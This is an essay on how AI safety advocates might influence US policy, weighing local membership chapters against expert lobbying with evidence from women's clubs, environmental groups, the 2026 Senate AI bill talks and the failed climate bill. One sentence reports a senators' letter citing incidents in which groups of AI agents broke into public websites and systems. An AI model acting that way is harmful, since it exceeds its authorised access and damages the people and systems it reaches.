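*Women's Associations and the Enactment of Mothers' Pensions in the United States* (Skocpol, Abend-Wein and colleagues, 1993) examines why some states enacted these pensions sooner than others. It compares the states' economic conditions, culture, elections, government institutions, earlier policies and the strength of business, labor and women's groups, and concludes that widespread federations of women's groups strongly influenced when states enacted pensions. Smaller states without much industry were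 often among the first, so big-city reformers and factory workers cannot be the whole explanation.

The main federations were the General Federation of Women's Clubs and the National Congress of Mothers, which later became the PTA. Both had state bodies and local clubs, so a resolution passed at a national convention could reach a legislator as a request from women in his own town. In most states these women could not vote, but they could influence his wife, his neighbors and the local newspaper.

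*Revisiting Mothers' Pensions* (Olasky and Greenberg 2017) criticized the study's statistics. The study chose its explanatory factors by backward stepwise regression, which starts with a long list and repeatedly drops the weakest. The factors that remain tend to look stronger than they are, because some survive by luck. Olasky and Greenberg also thought the study's measure of time to adoption might be biased. They rebuilt most of the data and used event history methods, which estimate how likely a state without a law is to pass one at each point in time. Their results supported several of the original claims.

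Better statistics cannot settle whether the clubs caused the laws. States where women organized widely may have been more open to social reform anyway, and club leaders may have campaigned hardest where a bill already looked likely to pass. The sociologist Domhoff, who believes that business owners hold most of the power in American politics, thinks Skocpol's account resembles the pluralism of the 1950s, a theory that explained policy by competition among many groups. Widows' pensions are a poor test of which view is right, because they cost employers little. The clubs' success is therefore weak evidence that chapters can defeat a well-funded industry, as AI safety groups would need them to do.

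Winning in the states also did not bring a quick federal law. Congress adopted a national version only in the Social Security Act of 1935, 24 years after Illinois acted. It moved faster on the Sheppard-Towner Act of 1921, which paid for health services for mothers and infants. The Institute for Family Studies' *How Women Went to Washington and Successfully Lobbied for Stronger Families* credits the same federations for that law. But women had won the vote nationwide in 1920, so members of Congress may have worried about millions of new voters as much as about the clubs. Congress let the program expire in 1929, after it became clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

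### Strong chapters and weak ones

The Sierra Club, an environmental organization, is useful for studying why some chapters achieve more than others, because its local groups share a name, national policies and rules. Kenneth Andrews, Marshall Ganz and colleagues surveyed these groups and their leaders for *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (2010). They judged each group by whether the public and officials recognized it, how many members took part and how well it developed leaders.

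Money and a sympathetic local population helped. But groups also did better if they had more committed activists, built up their own organization and ran an active program, all of which a group can change. So a chapter in Kansas could succeed even though Kansas has few sympathizers. The study did not measure votes in Congress, and groups with good prospects may attract committed people more easily. Ganz, who also worked on *A Nation of Organizers*, spent years organizing farm workers and teaches organizing, so he came to the subject with a view of what works.

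In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), Hahrie Han, who also co-wrote the Sierra Club study, compared more active and less active chapters of two national associations, one for environmentalists and one for doctors. She distinguished two ways of involving people.

*Mobilizing* means getting as many people as possible to take a small, easy action, such as signing a petition or calling an office. *Organizing* means training people to lead. The organizer gets to know a new member, gives her a responsibility such as running a meeting, and discusses afterward how it went. Han found that the most active chapters did both. Some of the weaker ones depended on what she calls lone wolves, activists who try to gain influence by becoming experts and do most of the work themselves. A movement made up largely of researchers could easily come to depend on lone wolves too.

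Suppose an organizer in Wichita has 1,000 email addresses. If 2 percent respond to an appeal, she gets 20 calls to the representative this week. If she instead spends a year training ten leaders who can each persuade eight people to call, she gets 80 calls, and the leaders can do it again after she moves away. Even 80 is less than half of the roughly 190 contacts that the Michigan phone experiment would imply for a congressional district. The training will produce almost no calls for a bill that comes up in its third month, so a campaign that expects early votes also needs some mobilizing.

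Han's evidence comes from a small number of chapters, and active communities may produce good organizers as well as result from their work. Her distinction is still useful for judging AI safety groups, because a group can report thousands of emails sent without having trained anyone.

### Did environmental members change votes?

Environmental groups offer a more direct check, because researchers can compare where their members live with how Congress votes. *The Grass Roots Connection* (Linda Fowler and Ronald Shaiko, 1987) made this comparison for the Senate and found that environmental activists had only a small effect on votes. A senator's party and policy views mattered far more than pressure from activists at home. The activists had particular trouble influencing Republicans, who paid more attention to people from their own side. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, who lean heavily Democratic,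 would probably have the same trouble.

Later work on the House is more encouraging. Anderson (2013), in *Joining Up*, reports from her earlier research that representatives with more members of environmental groups in their districts voted for environmental legislation more often. This held for both parties, even after she adjusted for income, local industries and each representative's general ideology. Membership lists are better evidence than a survey, because people can easily tell a pollster falsely that they belong to a group. But the result is a correlation, and a district with many members probably has many other voters who care about the environment.

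Fowler and Shaiko also describe a case that fits the more optimistic view. In 1985, House members rejected a strong bill to clean up hazardous waste and replaced it with a much weaker one. The Sierra Club activated its network in more than 200 districts, and after five months of pressure the House passed a stronger bill by 391 to 33. Email campaigns didn't exist then, so the club depended on people it could already reach. Its task was also easier than that of AI safety groups, because the House had passed a similar bill by a large majority the year before and voters can see a leaking waste dump.

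Chapters may do more to get a subject discussed than to get a law passed. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) found that the environmental movement directly affected which issues Congress took up, but did not find the same effect on whether it passed laws. If the same is true for AI, local members could help persuade a committee chair to hold a hearing on safety tests, but something else would have to win the votes for cloture.

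### From chapters to mailing lists

Skocpol and colleagues date the general decline of membership federations to after the mid-1960s. In *Diminished Democracy* (2003), Skocpol explains why professionally run advocacy groups replaced them. Fewer people wanted to join single-sex and racially segregated lodges, and women who had once run local clubs took paid jobs. Foundations offered grants, and computerized mailing lists let a small staff raise money from strangers. Congress hired more aides and federal agencies wrote more rules, so a lawyer in Washington could accomplish things that had once required a large letter-writing campaign.

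Skocpol thinks the country lost organizations in which people of different classes met as members and learned to run things. A group funded by grants and donations has little reason to recruit a mechanic in Topeka who may never give it $100. She later used a similar argument to explain why climate legislation failed in 2010. Her critics reply that many of the old federations excluded Black Americans, and that professional groups helped win major environmental, consumer and civil rights laws. Chapters also never disappeared entirely. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, founded in 1980, relied heavily on them.

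A cause can have members in most districts without local chapters. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which has none, had 345,533 members in 1996, according to Anderson. That is an average of about 790 per House district, more than either threshold in the model of 43,500 supporters. Members were spread very unevenly, though, and half of all zip codes had two or fewer. Anderson's state rankings for three large groups, including NRDC, also contain some surprises, such as California ranking behind Mississippi and Louisiana. Joining NRDC required only a donation, so it is unclear whether any of these members would visit an office.

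AI safety has mostly followed the newer model of researchers, lobbyists and large donors, although PauseAI US has started local groups.

### Can online groups do the same job faster?

The internet has made it so easy to reach people that slow local work may seem unnecessary. In January 2012, Wikipedia closed its English site for a day to protest two bills against online piracy, and Google and other sites joined the protest. ProPublica, a news organization, counted 31 declared opponents in Congress before the protest and 101 a day later. The Senate majority leader then postponed a vote, and neither bill passed.

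No federation could have worked that quickly. But the protesters wanted to stop a bill, which is easier than passing one, and some of the world's most visited websites were on their side. AI safety groups would be more likely to face opposition from the large technology companies. They would also need more than mass emails. In an experiment that the political scientist John Cluverius published in 2017, such emails gave legislators little reason to think that their voters cared about an issue.

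Indivisible, a progressive group, used the internet to start chapters. In December 2016, former congressional aides posted a guide to pressing members of Congress. Thousands of local groups signed up within months, and by Indivisible's own count there were at least two in every congressional district. This suggests that a movement can spread across the country much faster than the old federations did. But Indivisible's growth also depended on millions of people being alarmed by the same election, and AI risk does not yet alarm people to that degree. If an incident changed that, a group with instructions and a few trained leaders ready would gain far more than one starting from nothing.

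### What chapters cost

Members who pay dues and elect leaders may want to change what the organization does. Women's clubs in Maine and Utah formed state federations on their own and pressed the national leaders in New York to accept them. The Sierra Club had a more serious dispute over immigration. In 1998, about 60 percent of voting members chose to keep the club neutral rather than have it call for lower immigration. Supporters of restrictions ran candidates for the board in 2004 and lost.

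An AI safety federation should expect similar fights. New members in Ohio might care most about jobs or electricity prices, and their delegates could vote to put those issues ahead of the loss of human control. National staff could write a narrow purpose into the organization's rules, but members have less reason to attend meetings if they cannot decide anything important. Donors who fund chapters to get a testing law may end up with an organization that would rather campaign against data centers.

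According to a 2013 LSE analysis of interest groups, cause groups mostly attract people who are already politically active and direct their energy, without making them more active. If so, an AI safety chapter in Tulsa would compete with other groups for the small number of people there who are already active. Han's work suggests that good organizers can get people more involved, though this takes much more of the organizers' time.

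Volunteers may not do the lobbying needed to pass a bill, either. Andrews and Edwards (2011) found that volunteer-based local environmental groups were more likely than others to engage in partisan activity and less likely to lobby. A chapter that campaigned for Democrats could make it harder for the national lobbyist to win over the four Republican senators needed for cloture. National leaders can set rules about endorsements, but enforcing them in fifty states takes staff, and leaders can lose a chapter if they remove its popular president.

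Local chapters also take time to build. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded in 1874, had state bodies in 60 percent of the states and territories by the early 1880s, but it did not enroll 1 percent of American women until the late 1910s. An AI safety group does not need to be nearly that large. It could probably start chapters in a few dozen cities during 2027, though most chapter leaders would still be learning the work when committees began voting on that year's bills.

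## How far can expert and elite lobbying go without a broad base?

Elite lobbying is faster than building a broad base. Training chapter leaders takes a year or more, and committees may start voting on AI bills within months. A specialist in Washington can brief a Senate aide within a week, without first recruiting anyone in the senator's state.

People who favor expert and elite lobbying argue that most legislators have no firm view on how to test an AI model, so whoever helps write a law on the subject can shape it.

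### Lobbying as free help

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying were mainly a way to change minds or buy votes. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that members of Congress agree with far more causes than their offices have time to work on. Lobbyists therefore pick members who share their aims and give them free help, such as research, draft text and news of what other offices are planning.

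Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant. Suppose a senator's office spends 200 hours a year on AI safety, and a group of specialists matches each hour with one of its own. The office gets 400 hours of work for the same staff time, and it may spend more time on AI because each hour achieves more. An office that spends no time on the subject gets nothing because there are no hours to match, so in this theory lobbyists have little reason to visit their opponents.

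An aide who handles technology for a senator who favors safety tests may also cover broadband, privacy and trade. A specialist from a nonprofit might help her in several ways.

1. He spends half an hour explaining how AI companies test their models and what outside evaluators are not allowed to see.
2. He sends her draft text with a one-page summary. She takes it to the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put it into legal form.
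3. He notices that one definition would exclude nonprofit evaluators and suggests another.
4. He tells her which other offices are interested and what the companies will probably object to.
5. Before the hearing, he drafts questions for the companies' witnesses.

The senator's opinion has not changed, but the senator now has a bill and can defend it.

AI safety suits expert and elite lobbying because the subject is technical and few lawmakers' offices have anyone who knows it well. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a senior Democrat on a House committee who thought the most extreme predictions about AI were wrong, but who wanted a special committee on AI because it could "do that work for me" and spare the office's staff from learning the subject.

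In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. The program placed them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow who works in an office for a year can help it far more than a visitor can.

Legislators are also freer to take advice when voters pay little attention to an issue, but that helps every insider, including those who work for AI companies. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in several countries. He argued that business usually wins when voters aren't paying attention, because managers have the expertise and the lobbyists, and that it loses much of this advantage once the public starts to care. If Culpepper is right, keeping AI safety a quiet, technical subject would favor the AI companies.

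They have already used that advantage. *In DC a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta and backed by Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, among others. Their lobbyists argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger to humanity and that strict rules would help China. Some important lawmakers then softened their warnings. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that major AI companies' lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter of 2026, as the prospect of regulation grew.

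Hall and Deardorff's matching-grant theory also suggests a limit to expert help, because it explains legislators' effort more than their votes. Specialists can make a sympathetic senator much more productive, but someone still has to give a reluctant senator a reason to care. Even with the 56 Senate seats that the Democratic caucus will hold from January, a testing bill needs at least four Republican votes for cloture, and some of those Republicans may not want to work on it at all.

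### What money and access buy

Donors are one possible source of that reason. In a field experiment, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local people about a bill. All of the prospective attendees had given money to campaigns. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices to learn that the visitors were donors, while the other 127 heard only that they were constituents.

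When an office knew that the visitors were donors, the member or chief of staff joined the meeting 12.5 percent of the time, compared with 2.4 percent otherwise. On a broader measure of senior staff, donors got access between three and four times as often. The design is strong because the requests were otherwise the same. But the percentages represent only eight and three offices, respectively, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller. Most donors still didn't meet anyone that senior, and the experiment did not show that meeting with more senior people wins a member's vote.

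Personal connections to politicians are also worth money to lobbyists. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost an average of 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection. Advocates who depend on a few sympathetic members of Congress likewise risk losing influence when those members leave, and many members who took an interest in AI will not return in January.

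*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, examines whether money changes policy outcomes. The researchers asked randomly chosen lobbyists what they were working on, then followed the resulting 98 issues from the Clinton and George W. Bush years for up to four years each. About 60 percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. A side's resources were only weakly related to whether it won, and allies within the government mattered more.

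Money may still matter despite this finding. Rich and poor groups were often on the same side, so total resources differed less between sides than between individual groups. Wealthy interests had also spent decades shaping existing policy, and they could win by keeping it. The sample omits issues that nobody could afford to lobby on.

The large advantage of existing policy both hurts and helps supporters of AI safety legislation. No federal law requires companies to test advanced models, so supporters of a testing law have to change policy, which most campaigns fail to do. When they oppose federal preemption, however, they are defending existing state laws, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

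*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known evidence that elites get the policies they want. They collected 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among middle-income people and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

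Gilens and Page found that the government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people favored it, and 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Once they accounted for affluent opinion and interest groups, the opinion of average citizens made almost no difference. Interest groups had a substantial independent effect. Business groups had the most influence, but mass-membership groups had some too.

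Critics think the study exaggerates the gap. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the statistical model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, and argued that its method tends to understate the influence of average citizens. In 2017, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent.

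Gilens and Page counted anyone in roughly the top tenth by income as affluent. That group includes AI company engineers, safety researchers, and many people who have never thought about testing laws, so the study doesn't show that AI safety can rely on its wealthy supporters. The result for mass-membership groups is more useful because it suggests that ordinary people can have influence through an organization even where polls of them predict little about policy.

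Cryptocurrency better supports the case for elite lobbying. In the 2024 elections, Fairshake, an industry-funded network of super PACs, spent more than $130 million, mostly on advertising that didn't mention cryptocurrency. About $40 million of it went toward defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Few voters considered cryptocurrency an important issue, but in 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for digital currencies tied to the dollar. The bill won 68 votes in the Senate, from both parties, which was enough to overcome a filibuster.

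But the industry wanted that law, the president supported it, and the industry had also signed up many cryptocurrency owners as supporters. AI safety advocates want to impose duties on an industry while the president opposes them. Brown might have lost anyway, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy tested the insider approach before AI safety became prominent. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. It aimed to persuade Congress to require audits of the most advanced AI systems and to let a small government office block any system whose audit was inadequate.

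Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported in 2025 that the staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. They also held panels and social events to meet new aides. Many aides had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, or had never heard anyone explain the risk calmly. The center wrote a complete model bill and revised it in April 2025 to rely more on private auditors, hoping Republicans would prefer that approach.

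Green-Lowe says the offices of three fairly senior members accepted the center's edits to their bills. The edits included giving a safety office more power and protecting its officials' financial independence. None of the three bills passed, which he blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. Several offices also invited the center to propose AI provisions for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

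He was asking for donations, so he had a reason to present the work favorably, and he did not name the three offices. He writes that the center met with most of the aides responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. Seeing most of the 535 offices that often would take more than a thousand meetings a year, so the staff must have been seeing a smaller group repeatedly. This would fit Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbyists who concentrate on their allies.

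The center's experience supports the argument that insider lobbying can shape how bills are drafted. With about six full-time staff on average, it got its wording into the bills of several influential members. It could offer help nobody else was offering. Green-Lowe says it was the only organization that publicly endorsed the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million proposal to make it harder for terrorists to order dangerous DNA. But wording in a bill has no legal effect if the bill dies in committee.

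The center's staff didn't think expertise was enough. Congressional offices often asked them what other groups thought of a proposal, because the offices wanted to back bills that could pass. The center therefore brought 14 university teams to the Capitol in February 2025 to demonstrate AI risks, expanded its network to 25 colleges and began approaching associations of teachers, social workers and firefighters. Green-Lowe argues that Congress is likely to ignore advocates who can't say whom they represent. A network of 25 colleges can include constituents from many states, but students move away and few senators would see them as typical voters.

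In a later post, he estimated that US AI policy work employed three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thought researchers already understood why companies have an incentive to release models too early, and that only political effort could change that incentive. He also thought waiting for better research would use up time the field might not have. One objection is that advocates need researchers to supply proposals that work, especially when the technology changes between drafts. The estimate also depends on who counts as an advocate. And moving researchers into lobbying jobs in Washington would add advocates without adding constituents in states such as Ohio.

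The center did not raise the money it needed and closed in 2025. Green-Lowe had predicted that after a serious warning about AI, aides who knew his staff would ask them for advice. Such a warning came in September 2026, after the center had closed.

Briefing lawmakers can still produce results with very few people. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes more than a year of work in Canada for the advocacy group ControlAI. Working alone, he briefed over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement on AI risk. Signing a statement carries much less political risk than voting for a law that an industry opposes, but few membership groups could have reached so many legislators so quickly.

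### What happened in September 2026

In September 2026, senators were already negotiating an AI bill when public alarm suddenly increased. The month is therefore a rough test of what insider access and public alarm can achieve together.

The negotiations began first. John Thune of South Dakota and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had moved an AI bill through committee in the previous Congress, and Roll Call reports that their new draft built on it. Ted Cruz of Texas joined them. None of the three represents a state where the AI safety field is concentrated, which counts against the idea that members take up the issue only when they have many organized supporters at home.

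Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes the terms Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

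On September 8, Jacob Coxon wrote publicly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon, a researcher, had quit the AI company Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, said much the same. Within days, according to Solender, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI.

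The warnings also helped older proposals. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing program. In their letter, they cited recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had broken into public websites and systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems.

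The Senate talks briefly seemed likely to succeed. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. One of the main disagreements was over who would run the safety tests, with Klobuchar insisting that developers test their models with government experts. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and opposed both light regulation and preemption by a weak federal standard.

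Republican leaders gave the negotiators little help. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson still preferred self-regulation. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, a week after Coxon's warning. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote that by September 16 the chance of action before the midterms was almost gone.

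Two weeks later the talks had stopped. Cruz said he was frustrated and told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two sides had no agreement and any markup would have to wait until after the election. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Mark Warner of Virginia tried to get his own AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican objection blocked it. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the IRS.

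Insider work had supplied Congress with people who knew the subject, a draft to argue over and several bills that members could revive. Alarm then drew attention to those bills and made more members willing to speak up. A few days of headlines reached members from Florida, Arizona and Ohio faster than any organization with local chapters could have. But neither the insider work nor the alarm produced an agreement on testing, a commitment from Republican leaders to hold a vote, or a president willing to sign a bill.

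They also had little time, because the House had only a few working days left before the election when Coxon posted his warning. Solender notes that Congress acts across party lines most often after a crisis, citing the 2022 gun safety law as an example. In September 2026, members were responding mainly to warnings and computer break-ins, not to a mass-casualty disaster.

Nobody can know whether organized supporters in more states would have changed the result, because no group had enough members in enough states to try. Such supporters could not have settled the dispute over who should run the tests, and several thousand calls to Texas might only have made Cruz more eager for a weak bill. But they might have made objecting to Warner's bill politically riskier for the Republican who did so, or given Thune a reason to put AI on the agenda at lunch.

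One comparison does suggest that local organization helps. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. Johnson gave a data center bill floor time in the House but did nothing on safety tests. Residents in many districts were already complaining about data centers and power bills. But local pressure may not have been the main reason, because the bill was also easier for Republicans to support since it did not challenge Trump's position on AI safety.

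The month also showed how a narrow base can make a cause easier to attack. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the administration's attempts to blame effective altruists for promoting fears of AI "doom". Critics called this a distraction from growing public concern. The accusation is still easier to make against a small movement with a few rich donors than against a veterans' group or a church network with members in every state.

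### Super PACs in the midterms

Donors on both sides then spent heavily on the November elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs as of November 6. PACs aligned with the technology industry spent $27.9 million, and those that favored stronger rules spent $44.4 million, about 61 percent of the total. Some of that $44.4 million came from groups that Gage calls AI populists, whose concerns differ from those of the AI safety field.

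The main industry network, Leading the Future, wants one federal law to preempt state rules. Its largest backers include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. These contributions add up to more than twice what the industry side had spent by November 6.

Two of the populist groups have a striking record. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, and so did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed. How impressive this is depends on which candidates they chose. If each of the 11 had an even chance, the odds of all of them losing would be about 1 in 2,000. If each was already 90 percent likely to lose, all 11 would lose nearly a third of the time without any help from a super PAC. (Both figures treat the races as independent, which they are not in a year when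 one party does well everywhere.)

Safe and competitive seats should therefore be considered separately. In a safe seat, a super PAC can add a victory to its record by backing a candidate who was going to win anyway. But it can influence the primary, when turnout is low and voters can't use party labels to choose. Valerie Foushee, whom Brad Carson's super PAC backed in her North Carolina primary, holds a safe seat. In a competitive seat, the general election can go either way, but the parties and other donors may spend so much that a few million dollars from an AI group makes little difference.

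Experiments support this distinction. In a 2018 review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how people voted in general elections. They found larger effects in primaries and in votes on ballot measures. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, so the review is weaker evidence about the television advertising that super PACs usually buy.

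In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of respondents rated AI and data centers as at least a major influence on how they voted. This is weak evidence that AI risk was already a leading public concern in November, because the question named the issue and combined it with data centers, which many candidates had linked to electricity bills. Local voters also decided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers. A senator could reasonably conclude from these results that voters dislike data centers, but still not know what they think about safety tests.

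Election results can show that a candidate survived an industry campaign, which may make other members less afraid of one, but not whether a member who won with a super PAC's help will vote as its donors want. Even if the member does, the money may not be the reason, because donors tend to back candidates who already agree with them. Spending totals can also miss influence. If a representative drops a testing bill because Leading the Future might spend $5 million against her, the group has influenced her without any spending that would appear in an election report.

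A recorded vote on a testing bill in 2027 would give better evidence. Researchers could compare members a super PAC helped with members of the same party who had similar districts and similar views on AI before the election. They would learn the most from Republicans who had no public position on AI when the super PAC began spending on their races.

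## Why did the 2009–10 climate bill fail, and what happened next?

The campaign for a federal limit on greenhouse gas emissions is the closest precedent for the AI safety effort. Scientists and professional advocates led it, and most Americans sympathized but didn't care enough to press their representatives. In 2009 the campaign had plenty of money, a president who supported it, and large Democratic majorities in both chambers. Its bill passed the House, but the Senate never voted on it.

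### The bill's path through Congress

The campaign wanted cap and trade, in which the government sets a yearly limit on total emissions and issues permits that add up to it. A company that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't, so most of the cuts happen where they cost least. Congress had used the method against acid rain in 1990, with support from a Republican president, and emissions fell at a lower cost than expected.

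Climate advocates hoped to repeat that success. In January 2007, several large companies and environmental groups launched the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which later included more than two dozen companies. Skocpol explains in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the members planned to settle the details of a bill among themselves, and the companies would then help bring in Republican votes. USCAP published its plan on January 15, 2009, five days before Barack Obama took office.

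Earlier Senate votes gave the group limited reason for hope. A climate bill won 43 votes in 2003, a revised version won 38 in 2005, and another bill won 48 in 2008. Supporters believed six absent senators would also have voted for the 2008 bill, but that would have brought it to only 54 votes, six short of the 60 needed for cloture.

The House passed the new bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and eight Republicans in favor, with 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against. Four of the eight Republicans could have defeated the bill by switching sides. According to the blog Swing State Project, half of the eight represented Democratic-leaning districts, and none represented a strongly Republican one.

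Members then went home for the summer, and Tea Party protesters filled their public meetings. The movement eventually had about 900 local groups across all 50 states. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the cost at $80 to $111 per household, according to EESI (2009), an energy policy institute. Few voters could judge between these figures. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent said they understood what cap and trade meant.

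Senators kept negotiating into 2010. In January, the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, which left the Democratic caucus with 59 seats. In April, an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, making it harder to offer oil-state senators concessions in return for their votes. Harry Reid, the majority leader, gave up in July. According to Earthjustice's *A Fresh Perspective on the State of Climate Change Legislation*, John Kerry, the bill's chief Senate negotiator, had told an audience that same day that it could advance only with a few Republican votes.

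### The comparison with health reform

Skocpol, whose research on old membership federations was discussed earlier, thinks the campaign put too much effort into bargaining in Washington and too little into organizing elsewhere. She mainly compares it with the campaign for the Affordable Care Act, which also had to get a huge, complicated bill through Congress in 2009 and 2010.

Preparations for that campaign began well before the 2008 election. The foundation Atlantic Philanthropies considered two proposals for building public support. One covered 15 closely contested states. The other, from a new coalition called Health Care for America Now, covered all 50 and aimed to press nearly every Democrat in Congress, including those who already said they supported reform. Atlantic chose the second and gave the coalition $27 million, starting in early 2008. The table compares the coalition with its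 climate counterpart, using Skocpol's figures.

| | Climate | Health reform |
|---|---|---|
| Main coalition | USCAP | Health Care for America Now |
| Members | Large companies and environmental groups | Unions, consumer groups and community groups |
| What leading members contributed | $100,000 a year and their chief executives' time | Two staff and $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash |
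| Field campaign | A separate group, Clean Energy Works, with about 200 organizers in 28 states from summer 2009 | The coalition's own network of local groups, from early 2008 |
| Spending | About $50 million on advertising by Clean Energy Works alone | $47 million in total over two years |

The climate campaign was well funded. Clean Energy Works spent more on advertising than the health coalition spent on everything, and a group led by Al Gore had another $80 million to $100 million a year. But much of this money went to television advertisements with general messages about jobs and clean energy. Clean Energy Works also started only after the House vote, and its 200 organizers averaged about seven per state. They had little time to find local people whom a senator already knew.

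The two coalitions also gave their members different incentives. A company could help write the climate bill in USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions to hold the coalition together. By 2010 they had a bill that many other environmentalists disliked and that almost no Republican senator would support.

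Brown's victory nearly ended health reform too. Many Democrats wanted to drop the bill, but Health Care for America Now's local groups pressed them, especially first-term House members, to finish it. The coalition gave up its main demand, a government-run insurance plan, but kept campaigning. Obama signed the Affordable Care Act in March 2010. No comparable network was pushing the Senate to pass a climate bill that spring.

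Skocpol shows that the two campaigns organized differently, but it is harder to show that this is why health reform succeeded. Senate insiders told her that Health Care for America Now had made little difference. She thinks they underrated it, but has no measurement to prove it. The campaigns also faced different tasks. Democrats had wanted health reform for decades and could pass it without Republicans, while climate advocates needed Republican votes to make up for those lost among Democrats from coal and oil states. Health reformers, like climate advocates, also made many deals with industry. Their success is therefore evidence for combining insider work with local pressure, but it is little help in judging whether local pressure alone would have been enough.

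### Was there time to organize?

Eric Pooley defends USCAP in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He is a journalist who wrote a book about the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, which helped found USCAP. He argues that the coalition's members never expected to win by bargaining alone. They also sought support from unions, churches and veterans, but those alliances stayed weak. He thinks they had no time to build a grassroots movement before the opportunity created by the 2008 election passed. He credits USCAP with getting the bill through the House.

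Pooley was defending his employer, but his point about timing is serious. The House voted less than eight months after the election, and an organization with local roots takes years to build. However, the health coalition was preparing for the same election and began organizing earlier. Climate donors were making plans in 2007, and foundations soon committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to climate work worldwide. A small part of that would have paid for a field network in 2008.

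There was some local organizing on climate. Mark Hertsgaard, another journalist writing in Grist, describes a grassroots movement that had helped block 174 proposed coal plants. Residents who oppose a particular plant can focus on a local permit, and they win if the plant isn't built. Turning those groups into supporters of a complicated national bill would have taken much more work, and many of their allies thought this bill gave too much to polluters.

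### The recession, the president and the filibuster

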